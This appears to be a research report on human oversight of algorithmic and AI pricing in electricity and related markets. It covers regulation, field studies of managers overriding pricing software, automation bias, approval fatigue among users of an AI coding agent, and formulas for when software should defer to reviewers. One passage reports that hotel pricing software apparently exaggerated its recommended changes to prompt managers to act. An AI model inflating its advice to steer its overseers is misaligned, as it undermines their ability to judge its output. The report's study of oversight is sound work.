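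A reviewer at Griddy could not have prevented the harm by checking each price, because $9 per kWh was the correct result of the formula and the price Griddy owed the grid operator. Refusing to pass it on to customers would have ruined the company almost at once. If each of its roughly 29,000 customers used 50 kWh a day, one day at the maximum price would have cost Griddy about $13 million, or nearly four years of monthly fees.

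A reviewer could still have paused the automatic card payments. That wouldn't have lowered the bills, but families would have kept their savings while regulators and courts sorted out who owed what. Review would have been more useful before Griddy sold the plan. The $9,000 maximum was public, so anyone approving the plan could have multiplied it by a household's winter use to estimate the bill after three days. That estimate would have been a reason to add a cap, and to use hedging to pay for it.

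Texas banned such plans for households and small businesses later in 2021. Larger customers can still buy them, but only after signing a statement that their bill could be several times higher in a month of high wholesale prices. The law defines the banned plans as those that pass real-time wholesale prices directly to the customer, so it isn't clear that the ban would cover a plan like Agile, which uses prices set the day before and has a cap.

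### Four sets of rules

| Place | Can a household have a price that follows the market? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Yes, if a supplier offers one | The supplier's own cap, and the right to choose another tariff |
| European Union | Yes, and large suppliers must offer one | Information about the risks, and explicit consent |
| Texas | Not one that passes on real-time prices | The ban |
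| California | Yes, in voluntary pilots and some approved rates | Approval of the rate by the state, and bill protection |

Ofgem's price cap protects British households on default tariffs. It does not cover Agile, which customers have to choose, and Octopus set the 100p limit itself. Since the supplier failures, Ofgem has concentrated on whether suppliers can survive a shock. It now sets them a capital target of £115 for each household that buys both gas and electricity. This makes a supplier more likely to be able to honour a price limit, but does not require it to offer one.

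EU law gives every household with a smart meter the right to a dynamic contract from at least one supplier and from every supplier with more than 200,000 customers. The supplier must explain the opportunities, costs and risks and get the customer's consent before the switch. A reform adopted in 2024 generally requires large suppliers to offer a fixed price for at least a year as well, and it requires national regulators to make sure that suppliers have suitable hedging strategies. EU law doesn't set a maximum retail price for dynamic contracts. An uncapped plan like Griddy's could therefore be legal in principle, although the cap on wholesale prices in Europe's day-ahead auction is lower than the Texas wholesale cap was in 2021.

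California's large private utilities need the state commission's approval before they can use a rate, so regulators there review the formula. Several utilities have tested hourly prices on volunteers. In Pacific Gas and Electric's pilot, the company compares a customer's costs under the hourly price with those under the normal rate, and the customer doesn't end up paying more. This protection limits what the results can show, because a household that can only gain may respond to a high price differently from one that could lose hundreds of dollars. A protected household also has no reason to drop out when prices rise.

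An older Californian trial did expose households to high prices, though not hourly ones. In 2003 and 2004, volunteers paid several times the usual rate on a few afternoons, with a day's notice. They cut their use in those hours by about 13% on average. That is enough to help the grid, but advance notice can't replace a cap, because a household that uses 13% less at five times the price still pays more than four times as much for those hours.

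### Prices for one person or one group

A supplier can use software to set different prices for customers in the same region, and some of these differences are open and easy to justify. Octopus's smart tariff terms included one deal only for drivers of Volkswagen, Audi, Skoda, SEAT and Cupra electric cars, who had to supply a registration or order number. Another was only for homes with a heat pump. Customers could read the conditions and see why they did or didn't qualify.

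A price based on a guess about how much a customer will tolerate is harder to defend. A supplier's model might use location, meter type, payment method and hours of use, all of which can affect the cost of supply. It might also use the number of years since the customer last switched, which has little to do with cost but is a good indicator of whether the customer will notice an increase.

Suppliers must follow data protection law, but British law has no single list of the data a pricing model may use. Ofgem and the Energy Ombudsman point out that the Equality Act 2010 protects customers from discrimination whether a person or an AI makes the decision. Leaving a protected characteristic out of the model may not prevent discrimination. A model without disability data can still charge disabled people more if it raises the price for homes that use power all day. The supplier would then have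 to show that it had a legitimate aim and a proportionate way of pursuing it.

Suppliers say little publicly about who inside the company signs off on such a model. Australia is a partial exception because the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can demand the information. The ACCC required retailers to describe how they set prices for different groups of customers for its *Inquiry into the National Electricity Market* (2024), which used data covering over 6.7 million households. The inquiry found that most retailers deliberately treat new and existing customers differently, so price differences between the two groups are often a written policy rather than an unintended result of the software.

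Recent laws on personalised prices mostly require disclosure, not approval. Since 2022, EU rules have required companies selling online or by phone to tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated decision-making. The rules expressly cover electricity contracts. They don't apply to a price that only follows the market, so an Agile-style tariff needs no such disclosure.

Since November 2025, a New York law has required any company that uses a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The law covers goods and services generally, so it probably applies to electricity retailers that compete to supply homes. It would not affect a regulated tariff that is the same for everybody.

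Customers can learn from a label like this that a model was involved, but they can't judge whether the price is high without knowing what their neighbours pay.

Australia considered a more direct rule. In a December 2025 draft report, the AEMC proposed that retailers charge everyone on the same plan the same price, which would have stopped them from quietly raising it for customers who stayed. Anyone could have checked compliance by comparing two bills, so the rule would have needed no reviewer. The consumer group Choice had alleged that people were missing out on an average of $430 a year because they didn't know they were on a more expensive version of the same plan. RenewEconomy reports that the AEMC backed away from the proposal in its final report.

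### A legal duty that reaches the pricing team

Since June 2020, Australia's Prohibiting Energy Market Misconduct Act has required electricity retailers to make "reasonable adjustments" to their prices when the cost of procuring electricity falls substantially and the fall is likely to last. The requirement covers households and small businesses on market offers, whether a person or a program set the price. A trigger based on the size of a price increase would miss a retailer that failed to lower its prices when it should have.

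The law seems to have led companies to check their prices, though it doesn't require internal approval. According to the ACCC's *Review of the effectiveness of the Prohibiting Energy Market Misconduct (PEMM) Act* (2025), retailers consider the ban as part of their price-setting policies and procedures. A pricing manager who wants to keep the savings from cheaper power has a reason to ask whether the company could defend that decision in court. This is the clearest evidence from electricity retailing that a legal duty about outcomes can lead a company to add an internal approval step.

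The evidence that the ban changes prices is weaker. The ACCC found that prices generally fell when costs fell, but that retailers tended to raise prices by proportionally more than costs when costs rose. It suggests the ban as one possible explanation, since it applies only when costs fall. But competition could also have pushed prices down, and there is no similar group of Australian retailers outside the law for comparison. The ban also applied for less than two of its first four and a half years, because costs had not fallen enough the rest of the time.

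By January 2025 the ACCC had assessed 11 possible breaches and investigated six of them in depth. *How to bring down electricity prices* (McKenzie and Reeve, 2026) notes that no retailer has been found in breach. The main obstacle is the test of whether a price adjustment was "reasonable". Retailers buy power years ahead, on different contracts, and spread a saving across many plans, so the ACCC has struggled even to establish what adjustment a company made. It wants the law to require retailers to show evidence that their adjustments were reasonable.

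The Australian Energy Council's *Strengthening the PEMM Act* (2026) objects that keeping data and reasons for every price change would be "an enormously expensive compliance burden". The council represents the companies that would pay, and the cost could be significant for a small retailer. But the objection also suggests that internal checks may leave few records for an outsider to examine. If a manager accepts a price change that a pricing model recommends, it should be cheap to store one line recording the model's estimate, the actual cost and the manager's reason. Without that record, a regulator can't tell whether the manager reviewed the recommendation carefully.

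In December 2025 Australia's energy department, DCCEEW, began consulting on extending the duty to periods of rising costs. One option, described in ACCC's *Strengthening the Prohibiting Energy Market Misconduct provisions* (2026), would have required retailers to get approval before raising a price by more than a set threshold. The department did not take that option forward. According to *Review of the PEMM Act* (2026) by EnergyAustralia, one of the three largest retailers, the department's reasons were that approval would turn a law about misconduct into price regulation, take up too much of the regulator's time and discourage new kinds of tariff.

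Whether review would take too much time depends on the threshold. McKenzie and Reeve put the number of plans in the market at 145,500. A regulator that spent an hour on each plan once a year would need about 80 full-time staff, or eight if the threshold selected one plan in ten. The concern about new tariffs is harder to answer, because a regulator has no record of costs for a product nobody has sold before and may reject it for that reason.

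From July 2026, Australian electricity retailers outside Victoria can raise a customer's price only once a year, as Victoria already required. The company still decides the size of the increase, but its software can't raise the price a little every month, either to see how much a household will tolerate or to keep each increase below a trigger.

### Customers who can't safely use less

The same price can inconvenience one household and endanger another. A patient who needs a machine to supply oxygen can't wait for a cheaper half-hour to run it. The machine might draw 300 watts day and night, or 7.2 kWh a day, which costs £1.80 at a flat price of 25p per kWh. That would cost £7.20 a day at Agile's maximum, and would have cost $64.80 a day at Griddy's price in the storm.

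Some rules depend on who the customer is instead of how far the price has moved. When California made time-of-use rates the default for households, state law required utilities to get consent from customers with a medical allowance before moving them, so those who didn't respond kept their old rate. Most other customers moved automatically unless they objected.

EnergyAustralia reports that from July 2026, Australian retailers that leave customers in financial hardship on an expensive plan must ensure their bill leaves them no worse off than the retailer's cheapest suitable offer would. In Victoria, customers who have been on the same contract for four years or more also generally pay no more than the state's default price. Neither rule requires a person to review the price, and both protect customers who don't read their supplier's emails.

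A person's judgement matters most when supply may be cut off, because a refund can't put right a mistaken disconnection. California bars utilities from disconnecting certain vulnerable customers without an in-person visit. EU countries must protect vulnerable customers and those in energy poverty from disconnection. British suppliers may not force a prepayment meter, which stops the supply when the credit runs out, on a household that depends on powered medical equipment. Without such rules, a wrong price set by software in winter could lead to unpaid bills and further automatic steps that leave a home without heating.

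Each of these protections requires the supplier to know who needs it. Lists of vulnerable customers leave out people who haven't asked for help, those who have recently become ill and those who don't want their supplier to know. Ofgem says AI can help companies find customers who need support, but a supplier that infers illness from a household's electricity use holds sensitive information that it could misuse when setting prices.

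Excluding every vulnerable customer from dynamic tariffs would be simple, but it would deny some of them cheaper power. A patient with a home battery could charge it at 2p in the afternoon and run an oxygen machine from it all evening. Under California's approach, the customer can still agree to the new rate. A supplier could also have someone phone these customers before the switch to check that they know the highest price they could face and have a way to cope with it.

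## How people treat price recommendations from software

No published study seems to measure how often staff approve, change or reject electricity prices that AI proposes. The closest evidence is Australia's review of five-minute prices, in which staff stopped two of five wrong prices produced by a program that doesn't learn. Researchers have studied similar decisions in fashion, hotels and the metal trade, where software recommends a price and a person can overrule it.

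These studies mostly judge a price by the profit or revenue it brings in. That makes sense for a shop, but a monopoly utility can raise its profit by overcharging. The results are therefore better evidence of how reviewers behave than of whether electricity customers would pay the right price.

### How often managers follow the software

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied clearance sales at the Spanish fashion retailer Zara. Each week, Zara's software forecast demand and recommended prices to maximize revenue, and a manager for each country accepted or changed them. The software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot, and Zara paid its managers in proportion to revenue, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations. In the winter sales of 2010, managers followed 61.0% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops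 and 46.4% in countries with franchises.

When managers deviated from the software's recommendations, they mostly set a lower price. Before the software arrived, they had tried to sell all their stock by the end of the sales, and many still did, although a shop can sometimes earn more by leaving some clothes unsold. Managers of Zara's own shops deviated more often when they had more prices to set, while franchise managers showed a weak tendency to rely more on the software. A busy reviewer may therefore fall back on an old habit instead of approving everything.

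Zara then showed managers the revenue measure that the software was maximising, which had no significant effect. But after Zara added a reference point showing whether the number was good or bad, franchise managers followed the software's recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often than before the two changes.

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) examined about 14 months of prices at nine hotels, mostly in resorts. The software changed its recommendation for a room about once a week, but managers changed the actual price only once every 35 days. When they did, they chose the exact price recommended 84% of the time, and 95% of the time if the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. These rates cover rooms whose price had previously matched the recommendation. In the full data, managers copied the recommendation in about two thirds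 of price changes.

The managers thus gave the least independent thought to the largest changes. This is a problem for approval gates, which often send large changes to a person. Garcia and colleagues explain the managers' behavior by the effort that attention takes. Accepting a recommendation took one click, while setting another price meant opening a new screen and typing it in. Busy managers looked only when the recommendation had moved a long way, and then chose the quickest way to deal with it.

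The hotel study's statistical model also suggests that the software exaggerated its recommended price changes by about 20% to get managers to act. In the model, the hotels' existing practice reduced losses from wrong prices by only 1% to 2% compared with never changing a price, while letting the software set prices would have reduced them by 4% to 36%. Most of that gain would have come from changing prices more often, so a utility with a yearly tariff would gain much less. Nobody has tested the estimate by letting the software set the hotels' prices.

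In a third setting, price recommendations raised profits even though staff rejected most of them. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, worked with an American metals retailer whose 17 salespeople quoted a price for each order. The researchers built a model of each salesperson from that person's past quotes. In an eight-day experiment with 2,075 quotes, the salesperson entered a price, and the computer then either showed the model's price or did not, at random.

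Salespeople accepted the model's price or moved towards it in 19.48% of cases. Even so, average profit per item was 11% higher across quotes that came with a recommendation. The model had no information that its salesperson lacked, but it applied the same judgement consistently, whereas a person's prices could vary with mood or the last phone call.

The acceptance rates in these studies are hard to compare. Zara's rate covers every recommendation, the hotels' rate covers only the occasions when a manager changed a price, and the metal retailer's rate includes partial acceptance. A utility could report very different acceptance rates for its pricing software from the same decisions, depending on which definition it used.

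### Which overrides help

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, software sets the price unless a person steps in. Managers responsible for a type of clothing can propose a deeper discount, and they did so for about 7% of prices. Other managers then approve these discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits the country, so they would not notice a bad price for one pair of boots.

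*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando blocked some of these overrides without telling the managers who had proposed them. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. The first experiment covered about 33,000 products for 15 days and included only the half of the overrides that a forecast had ranked least promising. Blocking them raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is probably so large because these products had been earning very little.

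In the second experiment, Zalando blocked all overrides in eight countries for 13 days. Among products with an override, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. Blocking the better half of the overrides, as ranked by the same forecast, reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, though that increase was not statistically significant.

The managers followed fashion and could spot a trend before it appeared in the sales data. But they set one discount for all countries, even where customers would have paid more, and some distrusted the software. Huelden and colleagues suggest using the forecast to block the overrides most likely to lose money. This would put a check on the managers as well as the software, although a forecast that misses the same things as the pricing software could block a correction the company needs.

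Kesavan and Kushwaha studied managers' overrides of software in an experiment at a car-parts retailer, though the decisions were about which products to remove from shops, not what to charge for them. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) reports that the overrides reduced profitability overall. Managers did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products.

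Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer estimated that using the model's price for every quote at the metal retailer would raise expected profit by 4.9%, and that giving complicated orders to the salesperson and the rest to the model would raise it by 7.8%. These are calculations from past data, but they point to the same division of work as the experiments. People did better where they had information that the software lacked, and worse where they applied a habit to a routine case.

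An analyst at Harrow Vale who overrides the 5.2-cent fuel charge because she found the same gas contract counted twice adds information. If she instead cuts the charge to 4.8 cents out of a habit of trimming large increases, customers still overpay, and next time she may trim a charge that was correct. A record of overrides that lists only the recommended and final prices would not distinguish between these cases.

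### RealPage and the pressure to accept

A company can also design its software so that accepting a recommendation is much easier than refusing it. The US Justice Department accused RealPage of doing this. RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents to landlords, including a product called AI Revenue Management. The department sued the company in August 2024 and later added six property managers to the suit, alleging that they unlawfully shared confidential data and aligned their rents. RealPage settled before trial, so the following account of how the software worked consists of allegations.

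According to the department, property managers reviewed the recommended rents every morning. They could accept many at once, but had to give a specific business reason for each one they rejected, even if they only wanted to keep the previous day's rent. Preferring another price was not enough. A RealPage adviser read each explanation and took any disagreement to the property manager's supervisor.

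The department also alleged that RealPage pressed landlords to turn on automatic acceptance. By default, it accepted changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, so a rent of $2,000 could rise by $160 in a week without anyone reviewing it. Landlords could change the limits or turn the feature off. But RealPage allegedly trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn it on with limits of 0%, which meant it accepted no changes, so that the advisers would later only have to argue for wider limits.

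Despite this alleged pressure, landlords' final prices were within 1% of the recommendation only 40% to 50% of the time between 2017 and mid-2023. The department also calculated that more than 85% of final prices were within 5% of the recommendation. The 1% measure suggests that managers used their own judgement, but it may understate the software's influence. A manager who changes a recommended rent of $2,000 by $60 has rejected the recommendation by that measure, but the software may still have determined most of the price.

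The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the settlement the department proposed that November. Under its terms, RealPage may not obstruct a landlord who wants to override a price, require landlords to accept recommendations, or reward them for accepting. Each landlord must set its own limits for automatic acceptance. The software must also let recommendations go below the price floor by the same percentage as they can go above the ceiling, because the department had alleged that only the floor was firm.

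Under other terms, the software generally can't use confidential information from competing landlords to calculate a rent. RealPage can train its models on such information only if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend that period by up to 18 months. The judgment would last seven years, or as few as four if the department decided it was no longer necessary.

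These terms protect a landlord's freedom to refuse a price, but they don't require anyone to review one. A landlord can still choose wide limits and let the software set nearly every rent. This is reasonable for an antitrust case, because the government wanted competing landlords to make their own decisions. If an energy regulator copied the terms, staff could object to a bad price more easily, but the terms wouldn't require them to look for one.

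Renters brought separate lawsuits against RealPage and many landlords. In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court had not decided who was right, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*).

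### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Even without pressure from a vendor, people check less carefully when a machine is usually right. In an experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that usually warned them of problems. Those students responded correctly to 59% of the problems the computer failed to warn them about. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97% of the same problems, because they had been watching the instruments themselves.

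Steady performance also makes people less watchful. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) asked people to monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability varied.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when no machine is advising them. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target, a task much like screening luggage. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many images without a target, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

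If price reviewers behaved the same way, they would miss a larger share of errors as the software improved. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 prices and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who misses 16% of them lets 16 errors through. If an improved model makes only 10 errors, the reviewer might miss 30% of them and let three through. Customers would be better off overall, but the company could no longer assume that its reviewer catches 84% of errors.

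In experiments with current AI systems, people still follow wrong advice, including people with relevant training. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six medical cases with advice from ChatGPT. All of the doctors had taken a course on using AI, and they were free to ignore the advice. Half received correct advice throughout, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The second group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the first.

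Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) ran experiments in which people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant. Compared with people who had no assistant, those who had one were about 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their results, but a faulty assistant still lowered their accuracy.

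Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a labelling task. When participants had to correct the errors they reported, they became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. A utility could accidentally create the same incentive if an analyst can approve a fuel charge with one click but has to recalculate it to object.

The largest record of approvals comes from AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as editing files on a person's computer. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. The company considered this a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. Like regulators' few rejections, the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove careless review, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

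Anthropic's figures from February 2026 suggest that experienced users of an AI agent watch for trouble instead of approving each step. New users let the agent work without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. This works for a programmer who can undo a bad edit, but less well for a price that customers have already paid.

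### Ben Green's criticism of human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that these weaknesses undermine many laws on AI. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government software. His first objection is that people can't do what the policies require. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, and they often override its correct recommendations and follow its wrong ones.

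Green argues that such policies can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. An agency that could not defend letting the software decide alone can say that a person has the final word. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who may have had little chance of noticing the error.

Harrow Vale's managers might, for example, refuse to let an unreliable forecasting model set the fuel charge by itself, but agree to use it if an analyst must approve each change. If she misses the double-counted contract, customers overpay just as they would without her review. The approval requirement would then have led the company to use a model it didn't trust, and the analyst would have approved the mistake.

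Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its results, even slightly. That willingness is helpful if the algorithm forecasts better than the person does. But if the algorithm is bad and the adjustments are too small to fix it, the finding supports Green's concern.

Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight the agency proposes. The public would then have to be able to review and approve this case. The equivalent for a utility would be to test, before regulators accept its analysts as a safeguard, whether those analysts can find errors in the model's forecasts.

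Some researchers agree with much of this criticism but think human oversight can work. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer can be effective if she has the power to intervene, understands the situation well enough, can control her own behaviour and has the right intentions. Johann Laux (2023) suggests designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, with safeguards such as limited terms and decisions by more than one person. Both proposals require more than a signature, so they are compatible with Green's criticism of weak policies.

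The pricing experiments are a stronger reply to the claim that people can't perform oversight. At Zalando, the better half of the overrides increased profit, and a forecast could partly identify them in advance. Pricing decisions are also easier to test than many of the public decisions Green discusses, because a utility eventually learns what its gas cost, while a judge who refuses bail never learns what the defendant would have done. Green's second objection remains strong wherever a company has this information and doesn't use it to check its reviewers. Ofgem warns that such reviewers may trust AI too much or too little.

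### Ways to improve review

Researchers have tested several ways to make reviewers more careful, mostly in medicine, aviation and laboratory tasks. One is to require people to answer for their decisions. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. These participants made fewer automation errors than the others.

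Asking people for a written reason can also change their behaviour when no AI is involved. Meeker and colleagues (2016) studied American doctors who prescribed antibiotics for infections that antibiotics don't help. Among doctors who got a computer prompt to record a justification that would appear in the patient's file, the rate of such prescriptions fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. The rate in the control group fell from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the prompt accounted for about seven percentage points of the drop.

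The doctors had to justify only the unwanted choice, and they made it less often. RealPage allegedly used the same method to discourage rejections. A utility that wants independent review should therefore ask for a reason for approvals as well as rejections. The reason should mention something the analyst checked, such as the list of gas contracts, because otherwise she can paste the same sentence into every form.

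Another method is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. At Harrow Vale, an analyst who had estimated 4.3 cents would have an obvious reason to investigate a recommendation of 5.2. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested 199 people using this method and other ways of slowing them down, such as making them wait for the advice. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they were only shown an explanation, but they liked the designs less.

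Forming a judgement independently doesn't guarantee that it is accurate, however. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from AI. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The metal retailer's salespeople also entered their own price first, which may help explain why they rejected so many recommendations. But because all of them entered a price first, the experiment can't show what difference the order made.

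Reducing the number of alerts is easier to justify, because reviewers tire of irrelevant ones. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received during a visit. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared warnings about dangerous drug combinations at two American hospitals. One hospital sorted the warnings by severity, and the other displayed them all the same way.

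Doctors at the hospital that sorted its warnings accepted 29% of the moderately serious ones, compared with 10% at the other hospital. They also accepted all of the most serious warnings, compared with 34%, but the computer didn't let them proceed otherwise. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways. Anthropic similarly reduced interruptions by confining its agent to a restricted part of the computer, which it reported in October 2025 had cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. It didn't report whether people then read the remaining requests more carefully.

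Planting errors for reviewers to find addresses the problem that real errors are rare. Airports already insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, then tell the screener that the image was a test. In laboratory searches, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave people short periods of frequent targets, with feedback on every answer. These people then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again.

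Seeing a machine make mistakes can also help people review its advice. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to use a computer that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. Those who saw it give some wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could fail. The study did not establish whether this also made them less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

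No published study seems to have tested planted errors on people who review electricity prices, but the method would suit this work. Harrow Vale could occasionally give its analyst a fuel charge with a contract deliberately counted twice, and withdraw it before it reached a bill. This would keep her alert and measure her catch rate. If she found 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate for errors of that kind would probably be between about 46% and 88%. That range is wide, but still far more informative than waiting years for a handful of real mistakes. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, since an analyst who easily finds a misplaced decimal point may still miss a contract that appears twice.

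## How to choose what needs approval

A utility can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some for them to find. It can then estimate whether a review is worth its cost and decide which prices to send for review. Computer science research on when software should hand a decision to a person helps with both questions, though almost none of it concerns electricity.

### When a review is worth its cost

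A review helps only if it stops a wrong price. Against that, it takes time, and the reviewer may reject a price that was correct. Six quantities matter:

- p, the chance that a flagged price is wrong
- d, the catch rate
- L, the loss if a wrong price stands
- c, the cost of the review and the delay
- f, the chance that the reviewer rejects a correct price
- R, the loss from rejecting a correct price

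Each review has a chance of p × d of stopping a wrong price, which saves L. It also has a chance of (1 − p) × f of blocking a correct one, which costs R. A review therefore pays when:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R

This example uses 1,000 flagged prices. The values for p (0.8%) and d (40%) come from Australia's five-minute market in 2021, and both are based on only five errors. The other values are invented, with L and R at $1 million each, c at $500 and f at 0.1%.

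| | Per 1,000 reviews | Average per review |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by stopping wrong prices | 3.2 × $1 million | $3,200 |
| Cost of time and delay | 1,000 × $500 | $500 |
| Cost of rejecting correct prices | 0.992 × $1 million | $992 |
| Savings minus costs | $1,708,000 | $1,708 |

The benefit is $3,200 per review and the cost is $1,492. If the catch rate fell below about 19%, the reviews would cost more than they saved. Two thirds of the cost comes from rejecting correct prices, although the reviewer does this only about once in 1,000 reviews. If the reviewer made this mistake three times as often, the reviews would lose money even at a catch rate of 40%.

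Anyone using this rule has to decide whose losses count. Harrow Vale's double-counted contract costs customers $2.8 million a month, but the company receives that money. If L includes everyone's gains and losses, most of the overcharge cancels out and few reviews seem worthwhile. If L includes only changes in the company's profit, stopping an overcharge looks like a loss. A regulator that wants to protect customers would include customers' overpayment in L and the company's shortfall in R.

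Refunds also change L. If a true-up returns the whole overcharge with interest a year later, the remaining loss is the hardship customers face in the meantime and the money owed to those who have moved away.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derived a simpler rule for AI systems built on language models. The system should hand a decision to a person when its chance of being right falls below this threshold:

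1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

With the same fictional costs, the threshold is 99.95%, so the system would send any price with more than a 0.05% chance of being wrong. But this treats the person as always right. For a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and rejects one correct price in 1,000, solving the longer rule for p gives:

p > (c + f × R) ÷ (d × L + f × R) = about 0.37%

A price must now be more than seven times as likely to be wrong before a review is worth its cost. A company that has just missed an error may want to review more prices, but if its reviewers miss many of the errors they see, it may first have to improve their catch rate.

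Both rules also treat each price separately, although one error can lead to others. For example, a fuel charge might be based on last month's unreviewed forecast. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm from an unreviewed action grow as a larger share of actions goes unreviewed. Reviewing only some actions can then be the best policy. If harm didn't grow this way, it would be best to review everything or nothing, depending on whether the expected harm from an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it. In one example, where the harm before any growth is a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. That share depends on how fast errors spread, which a utility would have to estimate from its own records.

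### Why more reviews can catch fewer errors

After a missed error, an obvious response is to lower the trigger so that more prices go to a person. The extra prices usually look less suspicious, so fewer of them are wrong. Suppose a lower trigger doubles the number of reviews but finds only two more wrong prices:

| | Original trigger | Lower trigger | Lower trigger, overloaded reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
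| Reviews | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong prices flagged | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a flagged price is wrong (p) | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Catch rate (d) | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Wrong prices stopped, on average | 3.2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Savings minus costs | $1.71 million | $1.01 million | −$0.49 million |

The middle column could mislead a manager because the reviews as a whole still save more than they cost, even though the extra 1,000 reviews lose about $700,000. Only 0.2% of the prices in those extra reviews are wrong, which is below the break-even point of 0.37%. A company should therefore judge a lower trigger by the prices it adds, not by the average for all flagged prices.

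In the last column, reviewers do twice as many reviews but stop fewer errors than before, possibly because they are overloaded. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If a proper check of a fuel charge takes two hours, 1,000 checks need 2,000 hours. Two analysts with 1,500 hours each can manage that, but 2,000 checks would leave them only 90 minutes for each one. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites evidence that patent examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

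Even with plenty of time, reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare or the software is usually right. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports the effect of rarity in checks for false identities, and *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports the effect of usually accurate software in searches of images that a simulated model had marked. Planting errors for reviewers to find may help, but Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that this mostly improved the detection of targets similar to the planted ones.

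It may therefore make sense to change the trigger with the workload. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a language model that can answer a question or pass it to a queue of experts. Passing on a question takes up an expert's time and may also make every later question wait longer. The best threshold therefore depends on the backlog, and when the queue is long, it can be better to accept a doubtful answer. When the experts were slow, an algorithm that accounted for the queue did much better in tests on medical exam questions than one that ignored it.

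Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that software sharing work with a person should account for the person's tiredness. Their simulated reviewer improves during a short warm-up and then gets worse with each case. Software that allowed for these changes classified images more accurately than methods that assumed constant human performance. Sharing the work also gave better results than leaving it all to the software or all to the person. The fatigue followed a formula based on earlier psychology research, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a price analyst tires.

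A flexible trigger would suit a company's own staff better than a regulator. If Harrow Vale knew that the regulator reviewed fewer charges in busy months, it could file its most doubtful charge then. The regulator could avoid this by keeping the trigger fixed and borrowing staff when the queue grew.

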